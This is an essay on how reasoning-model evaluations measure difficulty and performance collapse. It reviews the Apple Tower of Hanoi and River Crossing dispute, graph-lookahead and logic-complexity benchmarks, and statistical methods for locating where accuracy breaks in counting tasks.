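The revised preprint of the Apple paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. In their reply to critics, the team attribute the change to a shift in "puzzle dynamics" and do not mention that the puzzles they removed have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later published a version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its main text still specifies a boat of three for all puzzles with more than three pairs, which are solvable only if they stop at five pairs. The team respond to the main criticisms in an appendix.

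The collapse came at three pairs, where a solution exists, so removing the impossible puzzles does not move it. Unsolvable levels above a collapse cannot have caused it, but they can make it look permanent because every system will score zero on them.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, ten times each. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat, although the models in the Apple study had failed at three pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, which can carry at most five pairs across. With a four-person boat, it solved the puzzle for 100 pairs.

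That last result is less impressive than it sounds because the puzzle needs no planning when the boat holds four. Two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over, without ever separating an actor from their agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, so Gemini's success shows that it could write out a repetitive list of that length without a mistake.

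It also shows that the number of pairs is a poor difficulty parameter. With a three-place boat, the puzzle can't be solved for more than five pairs, and a four-place boat makes it easier. Even the corrected Apple series changes both the number of pairs and the size of the boat between the third and fourth levels, where the boat grows from two places to three.

### Output limits

For a large enough tower, the list of moves does not fit into 64,000 tokens. Lawsen counts about 10 tokens per move, and Khan and colleagues count about 8. By either count, 12 disks is the largest tower whose list fits. Its 4,095 moves take at most about 41,000 tokens, while the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take at least 65,500. Khan and colleagues add that reasoning before the answer uses another 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately hard puzzles. Even with that reasoning included, the list for 12 disks would just fit.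 The Apple team have since removed all towers above 12 disks from their results.

But the models failed long before this limit. A list for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance. An earlier draft of Lawsen's comment explained this by assuming that a model rewrites the whole list at every step of its reasoning, as the prompt seemed to require. The token count would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and the allowance would run out at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models do not do this on large puzzles. Lawsen dropped the assumption and conceded that most of the collapses came before nine disks, well within the limit. Khan and colleagues still wrongly claim that a limit of 13 disks corresponds to the reported failures.

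### Shortened answers

After that concession, Lawsen argued that the models stop early to keep their answers short. His evidence is a Twitter user's test in which a model broke off a long list of moves, with a note that the pattern continues and that the list was cut for brevity. An automatic grader would count this as a failure, even if the model could have continued correctly.

The first-error data are good evidence against the claim that the models merely abbreviated their answers. A model that does this makes correct moves until it stops, whereas the models in the Apple study typically made a wrong move within the first 100 or so. Some answers may still have been abbreviated, and finding out how many would require counting the failed answers that contain no illegal move.

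*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* describes a more direct test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only a few moves per prompt, and each new prompt started from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently at about eight disks and above. In another version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory. They did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and mostly went back and forth between legal positions without making progress.

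The researchers conclude that output length is not the main problem. However, they compare Gemini working in stages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 working in one pass, whose accuracies they estimated from Apple's graphs. Without results for Gemini in one pass, it is unclear whether the stages helped. (Hou and colleagues tested the same model both ways on Pauli strings, and splitting the task helped.) Ten attempts per level also give a standard error of 16 points near 50% accuracy.

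Even a perfect version of this experiment could not rule out the explanation that the model makes errors at a constant rate, because splitting the task would not help such a model.

### Random sampling

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so another possible explanation is that a long list gives more chances for an unlucky pick. Lawsen makes the broader point that small error rates compound over thousands of steps, as do Khan and colleagues. Shojaee and colleagues tested the explanation by setting R1's temperature to zero, so that the model always chose the most probable token. R1 then failed at 8 disks instead of 9, and in Blocks World it collapsed at 4 blocks instead of 30.

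The experiment shows that random token sampling did not cause the collapse. But it does not rule out accumulating errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong. The two settings are also hard to compare. At temperature zero, repeated attempts at the same puzzle give nearly the same answer, so each level is in effect a single trial. With random sampling, R1 solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles, and a model that succeeds less than half the time may well fail when it always takes the most probable token. The "collapse" at four blocks may therefore be one wrong answer to a puzzle that R1 could often solve.

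### The wording of the prompts

Lawsen also objects that the Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large puzzle, whereas near-optimal solutions are easy to compute. The simulator accepted any legal solution, but the models were not told this and may have tried to solve the harder problem.

The team do not address this point in their list of replies. In the revised paper, the printed prompt does not contain the word "minimum", although the puzzle description still gives the minimum as the objective. A similar question arises for Tower of Hanoi. In a printed trace for two disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refers to being asked for the minimum sequence, although the printed prompt contains no such request, and remarks on what looks like a typo in the goal position. It had already found the right answer,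 and the team present its repeated checking as an example of wasted effort. If the typo was real, some of the checking was reasonable. None of this would explain the collapse on Tower of Hanoi, where the shortest solution is also the best known.

### A program in place of a list

Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens. He gives no success rates and says he could not afford enough trials for a statistically strong result.

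He is very likely right, because the program is a textbook exercise of a few lines. The same program works for any number of disks, so writing it is no harder for 15 disks than for 3, and the test no longer varies in difficulty. The experiment shows that the models knew the method, but the Apple team had already reached a similar conclusion for Tower of Hanoi when they supplied the method and saw no benefit.

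Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to observe the models' reasoning and already had the answers. They compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly. Solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a correct program would show little about a model's ability to apply rules or follow a long sequence of steps. They also doubt that a model unable to follow such a sequence could be trusted to coordinate several tools.

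Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why we should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots give it a code interpreter and internet access. Testing the model with those tools is more useful for someone deciding whether to use such a product. The Apple study measures a narrower ability, carrying out a long procedure in text, which matters whenever no tool fits the task.

### Khan and colleagues on tools

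Khan and colleagues, at the drug company Pfizer, argue for tools in more detail. They say text-only testing creates an "agentic gap", in which models can reason but lack the means to act on their reasoning. Without tools, o4-mini failed every nontrivial River Crossing puzzle, including the one with five pairs and a boat that holds three. When allowed to run Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved that puzzle by searching through the possible positions.

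The two models performed differently on the puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, which is too large for such a search. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty rule and presented the invalid result. o4-mini also began with a faulty method, but it simulated the moves, found the mistake and switched to a working method that keeps pairs together. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign of two levels of ability, one to carry out a plan and a higher one to notice that the plan is wrong.

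The evidence is three ChatGPT conversations. Khan and colleagues criticise the Apple team for omitting confidence intervals, but they did not repeat their own trials. The success with 20 pairs is also weak evidence about whether models need tools, because the puzzle has the easy solution described above, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 100 pairs by listing the moves. The comparison at five pairs is more convincing, because the puzzle is hard at that size and o4-mini attempted it both with and without Python.

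They also suggest, independently of these results, that future tests run each puzzle in two modes, once in text alone and once with a code interpreter and persistent memory. The second mode would need puzzles that no short, familiar program can solve. Otherwise performance would stay flat as complexity increased, as with Tower of Hanoi.

### What the dispute settled

Both sides now accept that the River Crossing puzzles for six or more pairs had to be removed, and that the models failed on Tower of Hanoi well before they ran out of tokens. They also largely agree that the models had a correct method for solving Tower of Hanoi but failed to write out the solution correctly. They still disagree about whether to call this a failure of reasoning, which cannot be settled by running another sweep.

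Whether the fall was a cliff is still an open empirical question. The published numbers for R1, including the drop to zero, are compatible with a constant error rate per move. At such a rate, an accuracy of 18.2% at eight disks would imply about 43% at seven and 3% at nine, and a model with 3% accuracy has a 43% chance of failing all 25 attempts. The first-error data are evidence against a constant error rate, which cannot explain why a model would consistently fail earlier on a larger puzzle that begins with the same moves.

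Raju and Netrapalli tested whether the models were reciting a memorised solution. They labelled the disks randomly instead of in order of size, so a memorised list of moves would be useless. Accuracy fell in the same way as in the Apple study, which makes it less likely that the collapse happens where a memorised solution ends. The result does not rule out other difficulties with following a long procedure.

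*LEAD* (2026) could separate some of these difficulties. Its prompt explains the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the model has to write down each move and the resulting position. An evaluator can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or chose correctly but recorded the new position incorrectly. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and produces a single move. If it is accurate in that condition but makes mistakes on the same positions in the middle of a long answer, the accumulated text must be causing some of the errors. If it is equally accurate in both, the steep fall at eight or nine disks results simply from needing hundreds of correct moves in a row.

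## Generated tasks and the choice of a difficulty scale

The Apple puzzles have well-known solutions, and each offers only a few useful sizes. A task generator avoids both limits. It is a program that builds a new item and its correct answer from a difficulty setting and a random seed. An evaluator can produce as many items as needed at any difficulty level, and a model is unlikely to have memorised them.

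*REASONING GYM* is a library of more than 100 task generators. Its difficulty parameters include the number of nodes in a graph and the number of letters in a word. Other settings change a problem's structure, for instance by adding a type of constraint, or only its style, such as the variable names.

The obvious parameter to raise is the size of the problem, but size can mislead, as the number of pairs does in River Crossing.

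### Large graphs that need little search

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. The 2023 benchmark NLGraph tests whether a model can tell if a path connects two nodes, and it grades difficulty by the number of nodes. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran four models from 2024 and 2025 on NLGraph's hard category, which has 7,770 graphs. They asked for the whole path, not just a yes or no. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 scored 99% and 96%, while DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o scored 79% and 75%.

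These graphs have at least 26 nodes, but they are also dense, with a chance of at least 0.3 that an edge joins any two nodes. In a random graph with $N$ nodes and edge probability $p$, the average distance between two nodes is roughly

$$\ell = \frac{\ln N - \gamma}{\ln(pN)} + \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577.$$

For $N = 26$ and $p = 0.3$ this gives about 1.8, so the start and the goal are on average less than two edges apart. With 100 nodes and the same $p$, the distance drops to about 1.7. A sweep over the number of nodes would therefore make the prompt longer without lengthening the path.

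### Lookahead on a small graph

Rameshkumar and colleagues measure difficulty by lookahead, a quantity from earlier work on how transformers learn to search. The lookahead $L$ is the number of rounds a breadth-first search from the start needs to identify the correct first step, where each round extends the search by one edge in every direction. The correct first step is identified once the search reaches the goal, or once all the nodes reached in the latest round were reached through the same first step. The number of branches $B$ is the number of edges that leave the start.

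Their example has five one-way edges: 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3. The start is node 5 and the goal is node 6.

- Round 1 reaches nodes 4 and 3. Neither is the goal, and they are two different first steps, so the search goes on.
- Round 2 reaches node 1 (through 4) and node 6 (through 3). Node 6 is the goal, so the correct first step is 3.

The graph therefore has $L = 2$ and $B = 2$. The edge 2→3 doesn't affect either value, because no route leads from 5 to 2.

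Now suppose the path continues from node 6 through 7 and 8 to a new goal, 9. After round 2, nodes 1 and 6 are both still candidates. Node 1 is a dead end, so round 3 reaches only node 7, which comes after node 3, and the search can stop. The lookahead is 3, although the goal is five edges away, and it would still be 3 with another hundred nodes between 8 and 9. In a chain, where every node has one successor, lookahead is 1 regardless of length. Lookahead measures how hard it is to choose the first step, while path length measures how much the model has to trace and write down.

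### The Deep Reasoning Dataset

The Deep Reasoning Dataset, or DeepRD, contains graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches. To make one, the generator creates a correct path of $L$ edges and adds $B - 1$ false branches of about the same length. It then attaches more nodes at random and undoes any attachment that changes the lookahead. Finally, it shuffles the node numbers so that they contain no clues, and rejects the graph if the start has the wrong number of branches, if more than one path leads to the goal, or if the structure may repeat that of an earlier graph.

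The dataset has 2,220 examples, with ten graphs for each combination of lookahead and branches. An answer counts as correct only if the model gives a valid path from start to goal.

Rameshkumar and colleagues report that accuracy dropped abruptly to zero for all the models, and that the drop came at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. Accuracy fell later for the reasoning models than for the others, at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200. They could afford to test the full o3, also from 2025, only at lookaheads of 300 and 512. It scored 10% (one graph out of ten) with two branches and zero with more.

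"Abruptly" describes how the plots look. Ten graphs per combination are too few to measure accuracy precisely, and the study does not estimate the width of the transition. The results show roughly where these models stopped working, but not whether accuracy fell sharply enough to count as a cliff.

Increasing lookahead also increases the path length and the size of the graph. The correct path has $L$ edges, and the graph has at least $1 + BL$ nodes, which is 5 for the easiest setting and 12,801 for the hardest. The sweep therefore increases the amount of search, the length of the answer and the length of the prompt together. The earlier failure with more branches is ambiguous for the same reason, because going from 2 branches to 8 makes the graph about four times as large.

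### Chain graphs and token limits

Two controls separate some of these causes. The first uses chains of 2 to 1,536 edges, which require no search. The models did much better on these chains than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still fell quickly at large depths, so search cannot be the only difficulty.

When the prompt listed the edges of a chain in the order of travel, all the models were nearly perfect. Ordered and shuffled chains have the same number of edges and equally long answers, so neither prompt length nor answer length can explain the difference in performance. In the shuffled version, the model must also search a long list for each next edge.

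Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning in 20 cases with a lookahead of at least 300 where it wrongly reported that there was no path. In 15 cases it had left out a necessary edge partway along, and in 5 it had missed one of the edges at the start. After the omission, it usually continued correctly down the wrong branch. Of another 20 cases in which R1 gave an incorrect path, 16 involved an invented edge. Many of these errors look more like failures to find an item in a list, although Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is what fails.

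The second control addresses Lawsen's objection to the Apple study. The team checked the recorded reason each response ended. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limit, and they wrote less at the largest lookaheads than at medium ones. V3 and GPT-4o reached the limit at lookaheads throughout the range, so the check rules out the objection only for the reasoning models. The team did not count the few graphs that were too long for the models to accept, nearly all of which had a lookahead of 800 and 16 branches.

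The scoring could also introduce artefacts. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, extracted the path from each answer, and any mistake it made in copying a path of several hundred nodes would count against the model under test. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because scores on ordered chains were near-perfect, assuming the same extractor read those answers too.

### The same graphs written as proofs

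The dataset also presents each graph in words. Every node becomes an invented adjective and every edge a rule, such as "If someone is movo, then they are retil". The model is told that a person has the first property and must give only the next step in a proof that they have the last.

This requires a much shorter answer, yet the reasoning models failed at smaller lookaheads, about 16 to 32. Since the underlying graphs are the same, lookahead can rank items within one format but cannot predict where a model will fail in another.

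Asking for a single step also makes guessing worthwhile. With two branches, accuracy levelled off at around 50%, and with four at around 25%, which is what random choice would give. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy while writing fewer than ten tokens per answer, and the team suspect that it was mostly guessing. A half-success level means nothing in a test that a coin can pass half the time. The usual correction rescales the accuracy $a$ so that guessing scores zero:

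$$a' = \frac{a - 1/B}{1 - 1/B}.$$

With two branches, a corrected score of 50% corresponds to a raw accuracy of 75%.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also looked at how often such difficulty occurs in real data. In a large graph of facts from Wikidata, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median proof is 16 lines long and the 75th percentile is 32 lines. The team treat a line of proof as comparable to a unit of lookahead, which is a loose analogy. Still, users can use percentiles like these to see how often a model would encounter the difficulty levels at which it fails.

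### A weighted score for logical complexity

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, combine several sources of difficulty in one number. Their problems give a set of premises and ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The score counts the logical operators in the problem and the steps of reasoning, or hops, in its solution:

$$\mathrm{LoCM} = \sqrt{\sum_o \omega(o)\, f(o) + 2h}.$$

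Here $f(o)$ is the number of times operator $o$ occurs, $\omega(o)$ is its weight and $h$ is the number of hops. "And" and "or" have a weight of 1. "Not", "all" and "some" have a weight of 2, conditionals have 3, and an exclusive "or" has 3.5. For example, the rule "if the cat is hungry, it is either loud or hiding, but not both" contains a conditional and an exclusive "or", so a problem consisting of this rule and one hop scores $\sqrt{3 + 3.5 + 2} \approx 2.9$.

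The weights come from a search for the values that made the weighted sum correlate best with model accuracy on a separate set of problems, so a decline along this scale is partly built in. The weights also add little, since the weighted sum has a correlation of −0.391 with accuracy and the number of hops alone has −0.370. Counting just one kind of operator works worse, and accuracy then fluctuates at the higher levels.

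The team divided the problems into nine bins by score and tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025. They report that accuracy collapses abruptly in every model. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the models; guessing would give 33%.

| Bin | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4.1 Mini | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| 2 | 94.6 | 91.2 | 86.3 |
| 3 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |
| 4 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 77.9 |
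| 5 | 79.0 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| 6 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| 7 | 45.5 | 59.1 | 48.1 |
| 8 | 32.0 | 53.5 | 47.3 |
| 9 | 34.3 | 43.5 | 46.9 |

Qwen3-14B drops 24.6 points between bins 6 and 7, the largest drop between neighbouring bins for any of the 16 models. The other two models in the table never lose more than 12.5 points from one bin to the next, which is hard to call a collapse.

Taking the square root makes the decline look even steeper. If accuracy fell exponentially with the sum under the root, the transition width would be 2 when plotted against the sum but only 0.96 when plotted against its root. Zhang and colleagues chose the root because it spreads the problems more evenly over the bins and correlates slightly better with accuracy, which are reasonable grounds for a plot.

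A more serious worry is that the score might simply measure length, because longer problems contain more operators. To test this, the team compared problems with similar numbers of premises:

| Number of premises | Complexity score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1.4–2.4 | 96.8% |
| 1 to 5 | 2.4–3.4 | 95.3% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.4–4.4 | 93.1% |
| 1 to 5 | 4.4–5.4 | 85.4% |
| 14 to 17 | 5.1–6.3 | 77.8% |
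| 14 to 17 | 6.3–7.4 | 66.7% |
| 14 to 17 | 7.4–8.5 | 61.7% |
| 14 to 17 | 8.5–9.7 | 49.6% |

Accuracy falls by 11 points in the first band and by 28 in the second. The first band is weak evidence because a problem with five premises is several times as long as one with a single premise. The second band is much better evidence because the number of premises hardly varies, but it does not fully control for length, since a premise with more operators is usually a longer sentence. The decline within each band is fairly even, with no step larger than about 12 points. So the score captures something besides the number of premises, but this comparison does not support the claim of a sudden transition.

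### Levels without units

Utsho and colleagues wanted a difficulty scale that would work across tasks. Their April 2026 study uses nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Boolean satisfiability (finding true or false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses). Each puzzle has five or six levels, which are meant to represent comparable increases in difficulty. They tested six models from 2025.

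For each puzzle, a program called a validator checks the answer by fixed rules, for example by playing through a list of moves or testing every clause. An answer can pass, fail or count as a "collapse", which means that it is incomplete or the program cannot read it. Validators prevent a fluent but wrong explanation from earning credit, but they need testing. The rules of Checker Jumping allow a jump only over a checker of the other colour, but the published validator checks only that the square in between is occupied, so it would accept some illegal solutions.

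The average pass rate fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4. In the Water Jug puzzle, where the player measures out an exact volume with two jugs, all six models had perfect scores up to level 3, and only Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at level 4. The study reports declines "often exceeding 50%" past such thresholds but does not make clear whether these are percentage points or relative losses.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the levels have no unit. The text does not list the number of disks, clauses or empty cells at each level, so a steep drop between levels 3 and 4 may only mean that the puzzles grew more between those two levels than between others. The levels are also defined by how models are expected to perform on them. Level 3 is where "systematic errors begin to appear", and level 5 is beyond the capacity of typical reasoning models.

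The same level is not equally hard across puzzles either. All the models solved Rubik's Cube up to level 3, but only two solved Sudoku even at level 1. Since the token budget was the same at every level, some of the apparent collapses at the highest levels may have happened because the models ran out of tokens.

### Two settings and many parameters

*REASONING GYM* has the opposite problem. Its generators have explicit parameters, but the published comparison uses only an easy and a hard setting for each task. Between the two, o3-mini lost 71.9 points on code, 33.8 on graphs, 33.1 on geometry and 25.6 on algorithms. R1 lost 61.8, 29.6, 11.8 and 27.9. (The paper writes these as percentages, but they are very probably points, because it also calls the difference between 63.5% and 41.5% a "22% gap".)

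Two difficulty settings, "easy" and "hard", are too few to locate a break in performance. Each figure is also an average over a category of tasks with their own parameters, so several parameters differ between the two settings even if each task changes only one.

To find the break, an evaluator would have to take a single task, list every setting that differs, and raise those settings one at a time through intermediate levels, which the generators allow. In a training experiment on spelling words backwards, *REASONING GYM* started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever the model's performance passed 70%.

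### Testing a scale

An evaluator can find many of these faults by examining the items before running any model. The first step is to measure every property of the items that might matter, such as the number of words, the length of the answer and the number of options, and see what else changes from level to level. If two quantities always rise together, the evaluator needs to generate a second series that holds one of them fixed. For DeepRD, this series could consist of graphs like the extended example above, with a long path and a lookahead of 3.

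A solver, a program that finds answers itself, should then confirm that every item has one. A validator cannot do this because it only checks answers it is given. In Boolean satisfiability, adding clauses eventually makes most random problems unsolvable, and a model that has to supply a solution will fail every unsolvable problem, as models did with six pairs in River Crossing. The solver should also record the length of the shortest solution. A cube scrambled with many turns may need far fewer to restore it, so the scramble's length can overstate the difficulty.

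Shortcuts are harder to rule out, because the evaluator has to think of them first. Simple rules, such as always choosing the first option, should score no better than random guessing at any level. A less obvious problem is that lookahead assumes the model searches forwards. In the five-edge graph, a model could start at the goal instead. Only node 3 leads to 6, and only nodes 2 and 5 lead to 3, so it would find the path without looking at the false branch through 4. In larger graphs, the number of wrong turns in a backward search depends on the nodes that the generator attached at random, and neither $L$ nor $B$ measures this.

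The simplest way to control for prompt length is to pad the easier items with irrelevant material until all the prompts are equally long. Another is to use DeepRD's two parameters, lookahead and number of branches. Graphs with a lookahead of 100 and 2 branches, 50 and 4, or 25 and 8 all have at least 201 nodes. If a model did equally well on all three, graph size would explain its failures better than lookahead does. If it did worse at a lookahead of 100 than at 25, size alone could not be the reason.

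The scale should also agree with measures of difficulty not used to build it, such as the time people need or the number of steps a solver takes. Comparing them can reveal where problems get easier as the scale rises. For example, random satisfiability problems with three variables per clause are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable, so a sweep from three to six clauses per variable would make the items harder and then easier.

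## Dense scans that estimate where accuracy breaks

Even with a sound scale, raw results rarely show clearly where a system fails, because systems get some easy items wrong and some hard ones right by luck. A dense scan estimates that point by testing many closely spaced levels and fitting a curve to all the answers together. The counting study by Dai and Fan is worth following in detail because they describe every step of the estimate.

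### One question at every length

The model must count a row of identical items in the prompt, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between. Only the exact number is correct. The scan tests each length once, so the result is a sequence of ones and zeros.

Dai and Fan chose this counting task because the model cannot look up the total in the prompt. Every item adds to the count, and because the items are alike, the model cannot tie a note such as "40 so far" to a place in the row. They tested many models twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off, which gave 296 measurements. The models had no tools and could use up to 8,192 tokens per answer.

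### Fitting two success rates

Because the first wrong answer is usually an isolated slip, the estimate has to use the whole record. Dai and Fan assume one success rate $p_1$ up to some length and another rate $p_2$ beyond it, and look for the best place to put the cut. Suppose the record has $n$ answers and the cut comes after the first $k$, with $c_1$ correct answers before it and $c_2$ after it. The best estimates of the two rates are then the observed ones, $\hat p_1 = c_1/k$ and $\hat p_2 = c_2/(n-k)$, and the log-likelihood of the cut is

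$$\ell(k) = k\,h(\hat p_1) + (n-k)\,h(\hat p_2), \qquad h(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This is the logarithm of the probability that these two rates would produce exactly this record. It is never positive, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. The cut with the highest value is the model's counting capacity.

The cut must have $p_1$ above one half and $p_2$ below it. Otherwise the best cut might separate a stretch with perfect accuracy from one with 95% accuracy, and a small loss of reliability would be mistaken for the model's limit. If accuracy falls over a narrow range, the capacity is practically the same as the half-success level.

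Two rates always fit at least as well as one, because they have more freedom. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for that freedom:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = d \ln n - 2\ell,$$

where $d$ is the number of fitted parameters, and the curve with the lower BIC wins. A flat line has one parameter and the two-rate curve has three (two rates and the cut), so the cut has to raise the log-likelihood by more than $\ln n$. With 100 answers, that is 4.6. The cuts that Dai and Fan accepted cleared this bar by a median of 40. Where no cut clears it, they report only a lower bound on the capacity.

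The confidence interval contains every cut whose log-likelihood is within a set allowance of the best one. The usual allowance of 1.92 is meant for quantities that vary continuously, but the cut can only move from one length to the next. In simulations with a known cut and the study's stopping rule, intervals based on 1.92 contained the true cut only 78% to 89% of the time, instead of 95%. Dai and Fan therefore simulate 200 records from each fitted curve and use them to set the allowance. The resulting intervals contain the true cut 90% to 92% of the time.

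A scan stops once a cut passes the BIC test and the 95% interval for $p_2$ lies entirely below one half. Four consecutive wrong answers after the cut are enough for the second condition. Dai and Fan attribute the remaining shortfall in their intervals to scans that stopped with only a few answers beyond the cut. Such scans also cannot rule out a recovery at greater lengths.

### A fall that is not a jump

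The BIC test compares the cut with a flat line, and this is a low bar. Suppose an evaluator runs ten trials at each of eight levels and gets 10, 10, 9, 10, 4, 1, 0 and 0 successes. The best cut comes after level 4, with rates of 97.5% and 12.5%. An alternative is the logistic curve, a smooth S-shape:

$$A(L) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s(L-m)}},$$

where $m$ is the half-success level and $s$ is the steepness. The best fit has $m = 4.85$ and $s = 2.2$. The table gives the successes that each curve predicts.

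| Level | Observed | Two rates | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.75 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.75 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.75 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.75 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.0 |

The two-rate curve predicts too few successes at level 5 and too many at levels 7 and 8. The next table compares the fits and also includes the constant-error curve $p^L$, which assumes that each level adds the same number of steps.

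| Curve | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | 1 | −55.1 | 114.5 |
| Constant error rate, $p^L$ | 1 | −35.8 | 75.9 |
| Two rates, cut after level 4 | 3 | −19.7 | 52.6 |
| Logistic | 2 | −15.8 | 40.4 |

A model with two accuracy rates fits much better than a flat line with one, but the smooth logistic curve fits better than both. Beating the flat line therefore shows only that accuracy falls, not that it jumps. The constant-error curve, $p^L$, is the relevant baseline for identifying a cliff. It fits much worse than the logistic curve, so accuracy falls more steeply than ordinary accumulation of errors would produce.

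The logistic curve also yields a transition width, because it passes 80% at $m - \ln 4/s$ and 20% at $m + \ln 4/s$:

$$w = \frac{2\ln 4}{s\,m}.$$

In the example, this width is 0.26. Reading the width directly from the levels gives about 0.41, because accuracy is last at or above 80% at level 4 and first at or below 20% at level 6. With so few levels, much of the apparent width comes from the spacing between them.

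A single error on an easy item can also change the fitted curve. If the system had got all ten trials right at level 3, the best steepness would be about 3 and the width 0.18. A logistic curve that starts at 100% can only fit an error on an easy item by becoming less steep. Adding a parameter for errors unrelated to difficulty fixes this by letting the curve start slightly below 100%. Dai and Fan's $p_1$ does the same in the two-rate fit.

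### How far the models could count

In 256 of the measurements, wrong answers determined the boundary. The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, reached by Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, with reasoning on, while the scans could have continued to 3,000 items. In most of the remaining measurements, the model ran out of output tokens first, so the result is only a lower bound on its capacity.

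Newer models did little better. The median was 35 for models released in 2023 (only four models), 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Meanwhile, the median context window, the amount of text a model can accept, grew about 80-fold from the 2023 models to the 2026 models.

The two-rate fit locates the fall in accuracy but does not measure its width. The median width of about 0.1 comes from the five repeat scans of ten models. Dai and Fan pooled the answers from these scans and averaged them over 11 neighbouring lengths. GPT-5, from 2025, was last at 80% accuracy with 98 items and first fell to 20% with 107. Its capacity was 101 items. A constant error rate per item gives a width of 2, which would have spread the same fall from about 33 items to 235.

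The true drops in accuracy may be even narrower than measured, because averaging over 11 lengths turns a perfect step into a slope 7 lengths wide, and pooling five scans with slightly different boundaries widens it further. The measured drops for GPT-5 and o3 (also from 2025) were only 9 lengths wide. These are the clearest cliffs in any of the published sweeps, although the evidence for their width covers only nine models and one very unusual task.

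### Repeating the scan

Across the five repeats, the boundary had a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of the capacity in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, varied the most, even though it was the only one that could be run at a temperature of zero, which should make answers repeatable. Its first scan estimated a capacity of 320, with an interval from 315 to 320, while the five repeats gave estimates from 370 to 424.

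A narrow interval from one scan therefore describes how closely the cut fits that record, and a second scan may well fall outside it. The repeats also started at about 80% of the original capacity, so they could not have found a much earlier boundary. When Dai and Fan repeated scans from shorter lengths, the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash ranged from 290 to 394. They advise against drawing conclusions from differences of 20% to 30% between two models each scanned once.

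Individual answers were much less stable than the boundary. For Claude Fable 5, the five repeats were all right or all wrong at 59% of the lengths they shared. Independent draws at the same average accuracy would have agreed at about 70% of those lengths, though this estimate is somewhat too high because it relies on averages over the same five answers. The other nine models showed the same pattern.

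The same prompt succeeded on one occasion and failed on another. This is evidence that the intermediate accuracy near the boundary does not come from a mixture of problems that each have a sharp breaking point. Accuracy falls steeply there, but the boundary is not a strict limit.

### Changing the symbol

Dai and Fan tested counting in 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator. Some capacities changed severalfold between combinations, although counting should be equally hard whatever the symbol. The table shows results for four of the models.

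| Model | "a" with commas | "α" with commas | "a" with spaces | "a" with section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |

The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within models. The ranking of the models changed much less than their measured capacities did. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and the choice of symbols accounted for 6%. The rest came from noise and particular combinations of model and symbols. But the 16 models had very different capacities to begin with. Among six open-weight models with closer capacities, model differences accounted for 39% and symbol choice for 30%. A half-success level therefore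 depends on both the model and the prompt format, so comparing similar models requires testing them with several formats.

### Faults in the test

Some apparent limits came from the set-up. In one side experiment, Dai and Fan capped answers at 128 tokens to test different ways of writing the number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to reply with a bare number but wrote out its count until the cap cut it off, so its capacity, judged by scores alone, seemed to lie between 39 and 65. With the normal cap of 8,192 tokens, it was at least 320.

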